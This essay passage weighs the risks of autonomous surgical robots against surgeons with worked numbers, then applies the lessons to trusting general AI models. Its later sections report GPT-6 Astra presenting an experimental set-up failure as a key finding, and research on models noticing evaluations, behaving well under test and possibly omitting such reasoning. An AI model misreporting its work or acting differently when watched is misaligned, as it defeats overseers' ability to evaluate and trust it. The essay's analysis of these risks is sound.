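Researchers have argued for the same standard with driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who found that allowing the cars on the road once they are just better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* similarly argues that manufacturers must show that an autonomous surgical robot performs at least as well as a human surgeon. For an individual patient, the relevant comparison is with the surgeon who would otherwise operate on her, who may be better or worse than average.

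Four quantities decide the comparison:

- *r*, the share of operations in which the robot would make a serious error if nobody stepped in;
- *c*, the supervising surgeon's catch rate for those errors;
- *h*, the share of operations in which she causes serious harm by overriding a robot that was right;
- *s*, the share of operations in which she would make a serious error by hand.

If all these errors are equally severe, a supervised robot is safer than the surgeon's own hands only if

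*r*(1 − *c*) + *h* < *s*

The table applies this rule with *h* set to zero. The numbers are invented, except for the 39 per cent catch rate, which comes from the experiment with mock cutting guides.

| Situation | *r* | *c* | Serious harm with the robot | Serious harm with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 1% | 39% | 0.61% | 0.4% by hand |
| Better robot | 0.5% | 39% | 0.31% | 0.4% by hand |
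| Better robot, less watchful surgeon | 0.5% | 15% | 0.43% | 0.4% by hand |
| First robot, no surgeon within reach | 1% | 0% | 1% | 5% without an operation |

Supervised use of the first robot would be safer than operating by hand only if the surgeon caught more than 60 per cent of its errors. The better robot lowers that threshold to 20 per cent, but if she relaxed and caught only 15 per cent, operating by hand would be safer.

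Needless overrides raise the share of the robot's errors that a supervisor must catch. In the mock-guide experiment, surgeons rejected 23 per cent of the correct guides. If a supervisor took over needlessly that often, and then made serious errors at her usual rate of 0.4 per cent, *h* would be about 0.09 per cent. She would then have to catch 69 per cent of the first robot's errors instead of 60 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because taking over halfway through may be riskier than operating by hand from the start.

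*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that overseers can introduce errors as well as miss them. Supervision reduces harm only if the supervisor prevents more harm than she causes. If a robot erred in only 0.1 per cent of operations, a surgeon who caught 39 per cent of those errors but caused harm herself in 0.09 per cent of operations would make patients slightly less safe. She should still be there in case the robot breaks down, but she should be slower to override it. No autonomous surgical robot yet has a long enough record to justify overriding it less readily.

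A patient may be right to accept the robot if she has no surgeon within reach, as in the stroke example, but she should also count surgeons she could travel to. If the journey added 0.2 percentage points to her risk, surgery by hand in another town would carry a risk of 0.6 per cent, still lower than the unsupervised robot's 1 per cent. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, one woman who had travelled four hours to hospital liked the idea of a robot in her own town.

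Errors are rarely equally severe, so a comparison of error rates often needs to weight them by severity. A robot that nicked the bowel more often than a surgeon, but never cut the main bile duct, could have the higher error rate and still be the better choice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, recommend judging reliance on AI by what is gained or lost, not by counting right and wrong decisions. They compare a person working with AI to whichever of the two does better alone, and in many studies the pair did worse than the AI alone.

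### What a short clean record is worth

The confidence interval for the measured catch rate runs from about 29 to 51 per cent, which puts the harm from the first robot between 0.71 and 0.49 per cent. Operating by hand is safer across that whole range, so uncertainty about the catch rate doesn't change the decision. Uncertainty about the robot's own error rate, *r*, matters much more, because at a catch rate of 39 per cent the robot is safer only if *r* is below about 0.66 per cent.

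Suppose a hospital thinks its new robot is equally likely to be good, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, or poor, with a rate of 2 per cent. By Bayes' rule, used in the earlier example of regaining trust after a failure, each operation without an error multiplies the odds that the robot is good by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. The expected harm in the next operation is the average for the two possible robots, weighted by their probabilities, with *c* at 39 per cent and *h* at zero.

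| Clean operations | Probability that the robot is good | Expected serious harm in the next operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.76% |
| 8 | 53% | 0.73% |
| 20 | 58% | 0.69% |
| 100 | 82% | 0.47% |
| 300 | 99% | 0.31% |

Eight clean operations hardly change the probability that the robot is good. After 100, that probability is 82 per cent, but the expected harm is still above the surgeon's 0.4 per cent because of the remaining chance that the robot is poor. The expected harm falls to the surgeon's level after 142 clean operations. One serious error after the first 100 would lower the probability that the robot is good to 53 per cent.

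An operation counts as clean only if the robot made no serious error, including any that the surgeon caught. A hospital that counts only injured patients will overestimate the robot's reliability because it will miss the errors that surgeons caught in time to prevent harm.

How far to rely on a robot also depends on what the hospital believed at the start. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a cautious method for safety-critical software. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify and uses the most pessimistic starting point consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes a similar approach to driverless cars, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) does so for robots in dangerous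 places.

Suppose a hospital can justify only the claim that it is 90 per cent sure the robot's error rate is at most 0.5 per cent. The most pessimistic estimate of the chance of an error in the next operation starts at about 10 per cent, because the remaining 10 per cent of doubt allows for a robot that always fails. The estimate falls to 0.69 per cent after 20 operations without an error and 0.54 per cent after 100. It can never fall below 0.5 per cent, because the hospital hasn't claimed a lower rate. If the hospital had been only 50 per cent sure, the estimate after 100 error-free operations would be 0.78 per cent. At a catch rate of 39 per cent, that difference determines whether the robot beats the surgeon, so the hospital needs better grounds for its 90 per cent than the manufacturer's confidence.

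These calculations treat operations as independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

### When to wait and when to join a trial

A patient loses little by waiting if her condition is stable, or by choosing the established operation if it works well. In either case, other hospitals' results may show how far to rely on the robot before she needs to take a risk. Waiting is a poor choice if the disease is progressing and the alternatives to the robot are bad.

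If everybody waited, though, nobody would ever gather the evidence. A trial is a good option when the two operations have similar expected harms and nobody has a particular reason to think that this patient would do worse with the robot. In the example, choosing the robot after 100 clean operations would add about 7 in 10,000 to her risk, compared with 36 in 10,000 before the first operation. In a randomised trial, she would also have an even chance of getting the established operation.

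Trials also offer protections that ordinary care may lack. For studies of robots in cancer surgery, FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) lists long-term follow-up, regular reports to the agency and rules for stopping a study early.

### What patients can ask

Patients are supposed to be given this kind of comparison before they consent to surgery, but they aren't always. The first patient in Britain to have robot-assisted heart surgery died, and an inquest found that the patient had not been fully informed of how its risks compared with those of open surgery.

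The Royal College of Surgeons of England's guidance *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025) sets out what surgeons should add to the usual consent discussion when the technology is new. They should tell patients that the procedure is innovative, how experienced they are with it and where they are on the learning curve. They should also say whether a proctor, an experienced surgeon who supervises a learner's first robotic operations, will attend. Finally, they should describe the alternatives and explain that there may be risks nobody has foreseen.

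A patient can get most of what she needs from five questions:

- *Who or what controls the instruments at each stage?* For spinal surgery, Watkins and colleagues suggest that the surgeon explain who chooses the path of each screw, how the robot guides it and how the surgeon checks it, and then ask the patient to describe those roles. That would reveal a misunderstanding that a signature on a form would not.
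- *How many of these operations have you done with this robot?* Experience with another operation or another model counts for less. If the answer is "few", she should ask whether the proctor could take over. According to RCS England, a visiting European or American proctor in Britain may give advice but can't legally take over part of the operation.
- *What happened to those patients, and for how long did you follow them?* A complication that the surgeon has never seen can still happen, as *How to do it*, an article on difficult thyroid operations, points out. Long-term results need a separate answer, because the FDA based its clearances of robots for removing the womb, prostate or bowel on 30 days of follow-up.
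- *What would you recommend if you had no robot, and how do those results compare?* RCS England says that surgeons who can't offer an alternative themselves should know enough about it to refer the patient to someone who can.
- *What happens if the robot stops?* The answer should say who would finish the operation, by what method, and whether the team has rehearsed it.

Patients don't always ask about alternatives to robotic surgery. When the Vanderbilt researchers gave 50 patients a list of topics, 98 per cent wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot and 86 per cent wanted to know about the team's experience, but only 74 per cent wanted to hear about other treatments. Surgeons should describe those treatments to every patient, because a risk of 0.6 per cent is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Only 22 per cent of the patients wanted to know about payments between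 the surgeon or hospital and the manufacturer, but RCS England asks surgeons to disclose such interests even if the patient doesn't ask.

### On which cases does it fail?

A surgeon can make a mediocre robot useful by choosing the right patients for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one patient in ten has difficult anatomy. The robot makes serious errors in 0.2 per cent of ordinary cases and 8.2 per cent of difficult ones. The surgeon, operating by hand, makes them in 0.3 per cent of ordinary cases and 1.3 per cent of difficult ones. Across all patients, the average rates are 1 per cent for the robot and 0.4 per cent for the surgeon, the same as for the first robot above.

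If the surgeon used the robot for everyone and caught 39 per cent of its errors, 0.61 per cent of patients would suffer serious harm. If she used it only in ordinary cases and did the difficult ones by hand, the figure would fall to 0.24 per cent, lower than either she or the robot could achieve alone. But she would have to recognise the difficult cases in advance. If she spotted only half of them, the figure would be 0.42 per cent, and she would do better to operate on everyone by hand.

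Guo and colleagues distinguish the skill of relying on the machine about as often as its performance warrants from the skill of relying on it in the right cases. In this example, a surgeon who does one operation in ten by hand has the right overall level of reliance, but that helps little if she chooses the wrong operations to do by hand.

She should therefore ask the manufacturer for failures broken down by type of patient, and for the cases that the tests excluded. Some of the difficult cases are already known for robots that surgeons control. RCS England advises learners to keep to patients with a body mass index below 30, because internal fat hides the anatomy and makes it harder to work without a sense of touch. She also needs to know how the robot behaves just before it fails, and whether she can still stop it then. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that overseers in general need to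 understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to change it.

### Who may use the robot, and when should it stop?

Hospitals have to decide which surgeons may operate with a robot. The surgeon Alisa Coker explained the two steps at an American College of Surgeons meeting, as Fox (2025) reports in *Special Session Focuses on Credentialing and Privileging in Robotic Surgery*. Credentialing verifies a surgeon's training and licence, which she compared to getting into a garage full of cars. Privileging authorises the surgeon to perform particular procedures, which she compared to getting the key to one car.

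Regulators leave much of this decision to others. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says the agency neither supervises nor accredits surgeons' training. Coker said that leaders at Johns Hopkins rejected her first credentialing policy to avoid bureaucracy. They changed course a few years later, when the hospital's malpractice insurer refused to cover robotic operations without a credentialing policy.

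RCS England suggests at least 30 hours of simulator or laboratory training, with scores above 90 per cent, and ten proctored operations, or five for surgeons who have completed a robotic fellowship. It treats the first 20 operations as the early learning curve. The college calls its figures indicative, and they have changed since its 2023 guidance. According to *Robotic surgery governance structures* (Burke, Devine and colleagues, 2025), the college then asked for nine hours on the simulator and let surgeons go 90 days without a robotic operation before retesting. The new guidance allows 60 days.

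Ten proctored operations can show that a surgeon works safely with the robot, but not that she has mastered it. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a review, reports that surgeons typically need 5 to 20 operations to become proficient, but that the whole learning curve may extend to between 100 and 250. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* describes two surgeons learning the same technique, one whose results improved after 15 operations and the other after 42, and warns against making such counts a universal threshold. A hospital learns more from a surgeon's results and recordings of her operations than from the number she has done.

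Burke and colleagues searched for independent guidance on how hospitals should govern robotic surgery outside orthopaedics and found only three documents, all from surgical bodies in Britain and Ireland. All three recommend a dedicated committee. Burke and colleagues propose that the committee meet at least every three months, with a way to call an urgent meeting after an adverse event.

The committee should decide before the first operation what would make it suspend use of the robot, because agreeing on a limit will be harder once the hospital has paid for the machine and patients are waiting. *Using Bayesian event probabilities for monitoring clinical quality assurance* describes a method for calculating the probability that the true complication rate exceeds a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is 1 per cent and the hospital initially treats every rate as equally likely. Two serious injuries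 in the first 100 operations would make it 92 per cent probable that the true rate is above the benchmark, and three would make it 98 per cent probable.

If the hospital suspended use at three injuries, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of suspending a robot whose true injury rate was exactly 1 per cent, and a 42 per cent chance of failing to suspend one with three times that rate. Counting injuries is therefore too slow to be the only safeguard. The hospital should also record the errors that surgeons catch, review its rules after every software update, and stop using the robot after any unexplained movement near a major vessel, even if nobody was hurt.

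### Accountability and averages

Some people would object that patients may reasonably care who answers for an error as well as how often errors happen. In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, an interview study, a gynaecologist predicted that working out who was responsible for a complication could become a major ethical and legal issue. The rule can account for part of this concern, because an injury is worse for a patient who gets no compensation or explanation. A robot that leaves her without either should therefore count as more harmful. A no-fault compensation scheme would remove part of that disadvantage.

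A patient may still want a person to be answerable for what happens to her body, even if it makes no difference to her chances. She is entitled to that preference, and she should know how much risk it adds. If the robot's risk is 0.3 per cent and the surgeon's is 0.4 per cent, choosing the surgeon adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, which many people might accept. She should also check that the accountability is real, because a surgeon who can't stop the robot in time doesn't make her any safer, even if the surgeon would be blamed for an injury.

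The other objection, which does require correcting the rule, is that averages don't show who is harmed. Suppose an improved robot, under supervision, seriously harms 0.1 per cent of ordinary patients and 2.1 per cent of those with difficult anatomy. Using it for everyone would lower the hospital's average from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent, but patients with difficult anatomy would face a higher risk than the 1.3 per cent they face when a surgeon operates. The learning curve also spreads harm unevenly, since the patients in a surgeon's first operations take risks that mostly benefit later patients.

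Hospitals should therefore apply the rule to the narrowest group of patients for which they have evidence, but small groups provide little evidence. Only 100 of 1,000 patients would have the difficult anatomy, and the hospital could expect one or two serious injuries among them if surgeons operated by hand and two if they used the robot. Those numbers are far too small to show which method is safer. Until several hospitals have pooled their records, patients in such a group should have the established operation if there is a good one, and the robot only if they have been told that its average results come mostly from patients unlike them.

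## What carries over from surgical robots to trust in advanced AI?

Like a surgeon with a new robot, people who use general AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude have to decide how far to rely on a machine whose failures they seldom see. Research on surgery suggests that they should trust a model for particular tasks, expect human review to miss errors, and look for new evidence after every update. A fluent answer is little evidence that a model is reliable. Surgery is a poorer guide to how much testing a general model needs, because the model has no fixed task, its errors can stay hidden for longer, and it may behave differently in tests than in use.

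### Surgical robots that run on learned models

The two subjects already overlap in the laboratory. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, uses transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

General models can also control robots directly. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that its model Claude Fable 5.2 can control physical robots, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. A video shows robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under the model's control. On RoboDojo, a standard test with a simulated two-arm robot, the model did better than other leading general models and most AI systems built specifically for robots.

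None of this involved surgery, and a robot can recover from a mistake like dropping a bottle cap. But a company could build a surgical robot on a general model, and the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI already considers medical devices built on such models.

### Good at what?

A surgical robot's arms can deserve trust even when its stapler does not, and general AI models are just as uneven. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 on an index of overall ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. On software engineering, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167, so anyone who used the overall score to choose between them for programming would have picked the weaker model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa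 and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but did badly at software engineering.

Models with similar scores on an index can also differ widely on real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks its own staff do and graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. No model fully met the standard on any task.

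The size of that gap is uncertain. An earlier round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, had only 11 tasks. If the later round was about as small, the whole gap could come from two tasks that one model got completely right and the other got completely wrong.

People usually decide where to use a model by generalising from what they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of these generalisations across 79 tasks and found that, when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose for it.

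In an example with invented numbers, people give a weak model only 100 easy questions, and it gets 98 right. They trust a stronger model more, so they give it the same 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 99 of the easy ones and 90 of the hard ones right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 20, the weak model scores 58 and the strong one scores −31. The strong model is better at every question, but people trusted it with questions on which its error rate was too high.

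Surgical robots come with a label listing the uses the regulator has reviewed. Users of general-purpose AI models mostly have to draw up such a list themselves, as Epoch has begun to do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they dropped a simple chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task, and its staff still do the rest.

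### Judging an answer by how it reads

People who ask a language model a question often can't check the answer, so they judge it by how convincing it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well that works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

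Given one right answer and one wrong one, the 122 people who saw ordinary explanations scored the right one higher only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' internal probabilities, which these people didn't see, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The surgeons who judged cutting guides would have managed about 63 per cent on the same measure. The surgeons were experts, whereas most people in this experiment knew little about the questions, but people often consult a language model because they don't know the answer.

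People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be weak evidence of how much they trust the models in general, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only about half of them right. Someone used to a model that mostly answers correctly would overestimate it on such a set even if their usual expectations were sound. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

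In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The demonstration at the Swiss open day similarly reassured visitors.

Changing the wording helped somewhat. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, but people's own answers were no more accurate. The enhanced display in the pituitary experiment had a similar limit.

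This remedy also requires the model's confidence to be reliable, and the confidence that models express in words or numbers often isn't. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, like people, become more overconfident as questions get harder. A model's warnings would therefore be least reliable on the hardest questions, where users most need them.

Asking a model to check its own work has a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100 per cent. The totals averaged roughly 135 to 243 per cent, depending on the method, when the researchers presented the answers as the user's, and rose to between 198 and 315 per cent when they presented the same answers as the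 model's own. Hong likewise found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Steyvers and colleagues tested models much weaker than today's. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily make their work easier to review. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They are probably also harder for a reviewer to spot.

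### New versions every few weeks

A general model's record may no longer apply after an update, as happened with TruDi, and companies update general models far more often. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 65 per cent on Epoch's work tasks. In November, the models' successors scored 82 and 65 per cent respectively. If Epoch graded both rounds in the same way, one update made the model much better at this work and the other made no difference on average. Users could not have told from the version numbers which update would improve the model.

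Distrust can also go out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5 per cent at the index's launch to 15.8 per cent with Claude Fable 5. Better supporting software contributed to the rise, so a model's past results can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Mowshowitz describes another large gain with Fable 5.2.

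A client who tried the early systems and gave up may now trust AI too little. But Fable 5's success rate was only 15.8 per cent, so a client who gave it every project would still have been disappointed about five times in six.

### Open-ended work and hidden errors

SRT-H had a fixed list of tasks, and its engineers could see whether it had completed each one. People ask general models to do almost anything, so nobody can list all the tasks or draw a random sample of them. A run of successes in tests is therefore even weaker evidence about a general model's future work than about a robot's.

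It can also be hard to tell that a general model has failed. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the finished report would mistake the set-up error for a real result. If they planned their next experiments around it, the error might surface months later or never.

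Errors in surgery can stay hidden too. It took years to show that keyhole surgery was worse than open surgery for early cervical cancer, but researchers knew to count the women whose cancer returned. If an AI writes a report with a wrong conclusion, there may be no such outcome to follow up.

Supervising a surgical robot also differs from reviewing a report written by AI. The surgeon watching a robot has one patient in front of her, and the danger is that an instrument moves before she can react. Someone reviewing a report usually has time to stop and check, but the amount of work is an obstacle. Hong and colleagues point out that a person still has to find and fix every mistake in a model's output, which on open-ended tasks can mean redoing much of the work.

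### One fault in every copy

A fault in a widely used AI model can affect all its users on the same day, whereas a surgeon's bad habit harms only her own patients. Surgical robots that run the same software can also have the same fault, though a general model may handle far more jobs at once than any robot.

Shared faults also make testing less informative. Suppose a fault ruins one job in 1,000 on average. If it occurs at random, someone who checks 10,000 jobs will find about ten failures. If it instead ruins every job on one day in 1,000, for example after a bad update, the average is the same, but someone who checks 10,000 jobs on a single day has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no failures.

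A second company's model may not provide an independent check on the first. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* compared how models from different laboratories followed business policies. When two models failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 30 per cent. A reviewer comparing their answers would see agreement on that error. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such blind spots, and the figure could be quite different for other kinds of work.

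### Models that reason about tests

It is reasonable to worry that an advanced AI model will behave more carefully when it is being watched, a concern that doesn't arise with a bone-milling robot. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) read the reasoning that the language model GLM-5.3 wrote during standard tests of its behaviour. Occasionally, without being prompted, the model wrote about how its actions might change future versions through training. For example, it wrote that bad behaviour now could make similar behaviour more likely later.

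In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals and pursue them afterwards. Højmark and Newman don't report that GLM-5.3 did this.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined one stage in the training of an older model, o3. During this stage, the share of runs in which the model recognised, in its written reasoning, that it was being tested on whether it behaved as intended rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of such tests, even though the training itself included none.

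One test pushed the model to falsify records. It misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of runs late in that training stage, but in only 0.7 per cent at release. Over the same period, the share of runs in which its written reasoning mentioned grading or monitoring fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to stop writing such reasoning down.

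OpenAI warns that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may only make the model better at avoiding detection. An explanation that sounds honest may therefore omit what a supervisor needs to know.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. It's unclear how much this matters in practice. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or monitoring in only about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns, but that figure excludes any reasoning the model didn't write down.

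### Why AI might still deserve more trust than this suggests

Someone more optimistic about AI could reply that developers can test software far more thoroughly than anyone can test a surgeon. Putting a bound of 0.1 per cent on the rate of serious errors takes about 3,000 cases without one. A surgeon who does 200 operations a year would need 15 years to complete that many, whereas a company can run 3,000 copies of a model at once. A hospital cannot make a surgeon repeat last year's operations to see whether she has improved, but a company can repeat the same tests after every update and soon replace a record that no longer applies.

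This is a real advantage for tasks that a computer can grade, such as whether a program runs correctly. It is much smaller for open-ended work, because people have to grade the results, as Epoch's staff did. The tests may also be faulty. Epoch verified one of the eight AI benchmarks it reviewed in October, judged three to be flawed and had too little information about the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

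The optimist is also right that trusting AI too little can harm people. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people could reject the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and choose their own. The model was right on about half of all the questions but on only 39 per cent of those where people rejected its answer, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. But their own answers to those questions were right 33 per cent of the time, so every 100 rejections left them with about six fewer right answers.

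A person who can't reach a doctor or lawyer could lose a great deal by ignoring good advice from an AI model. The sensible comparison is between the model and the help she would otherwise get, as it is for a surgical robot and a patient far from any surgeon. This comparison is harder for a general model because few people have measured how often the model errs on her kind of question, or how often she would err without it.
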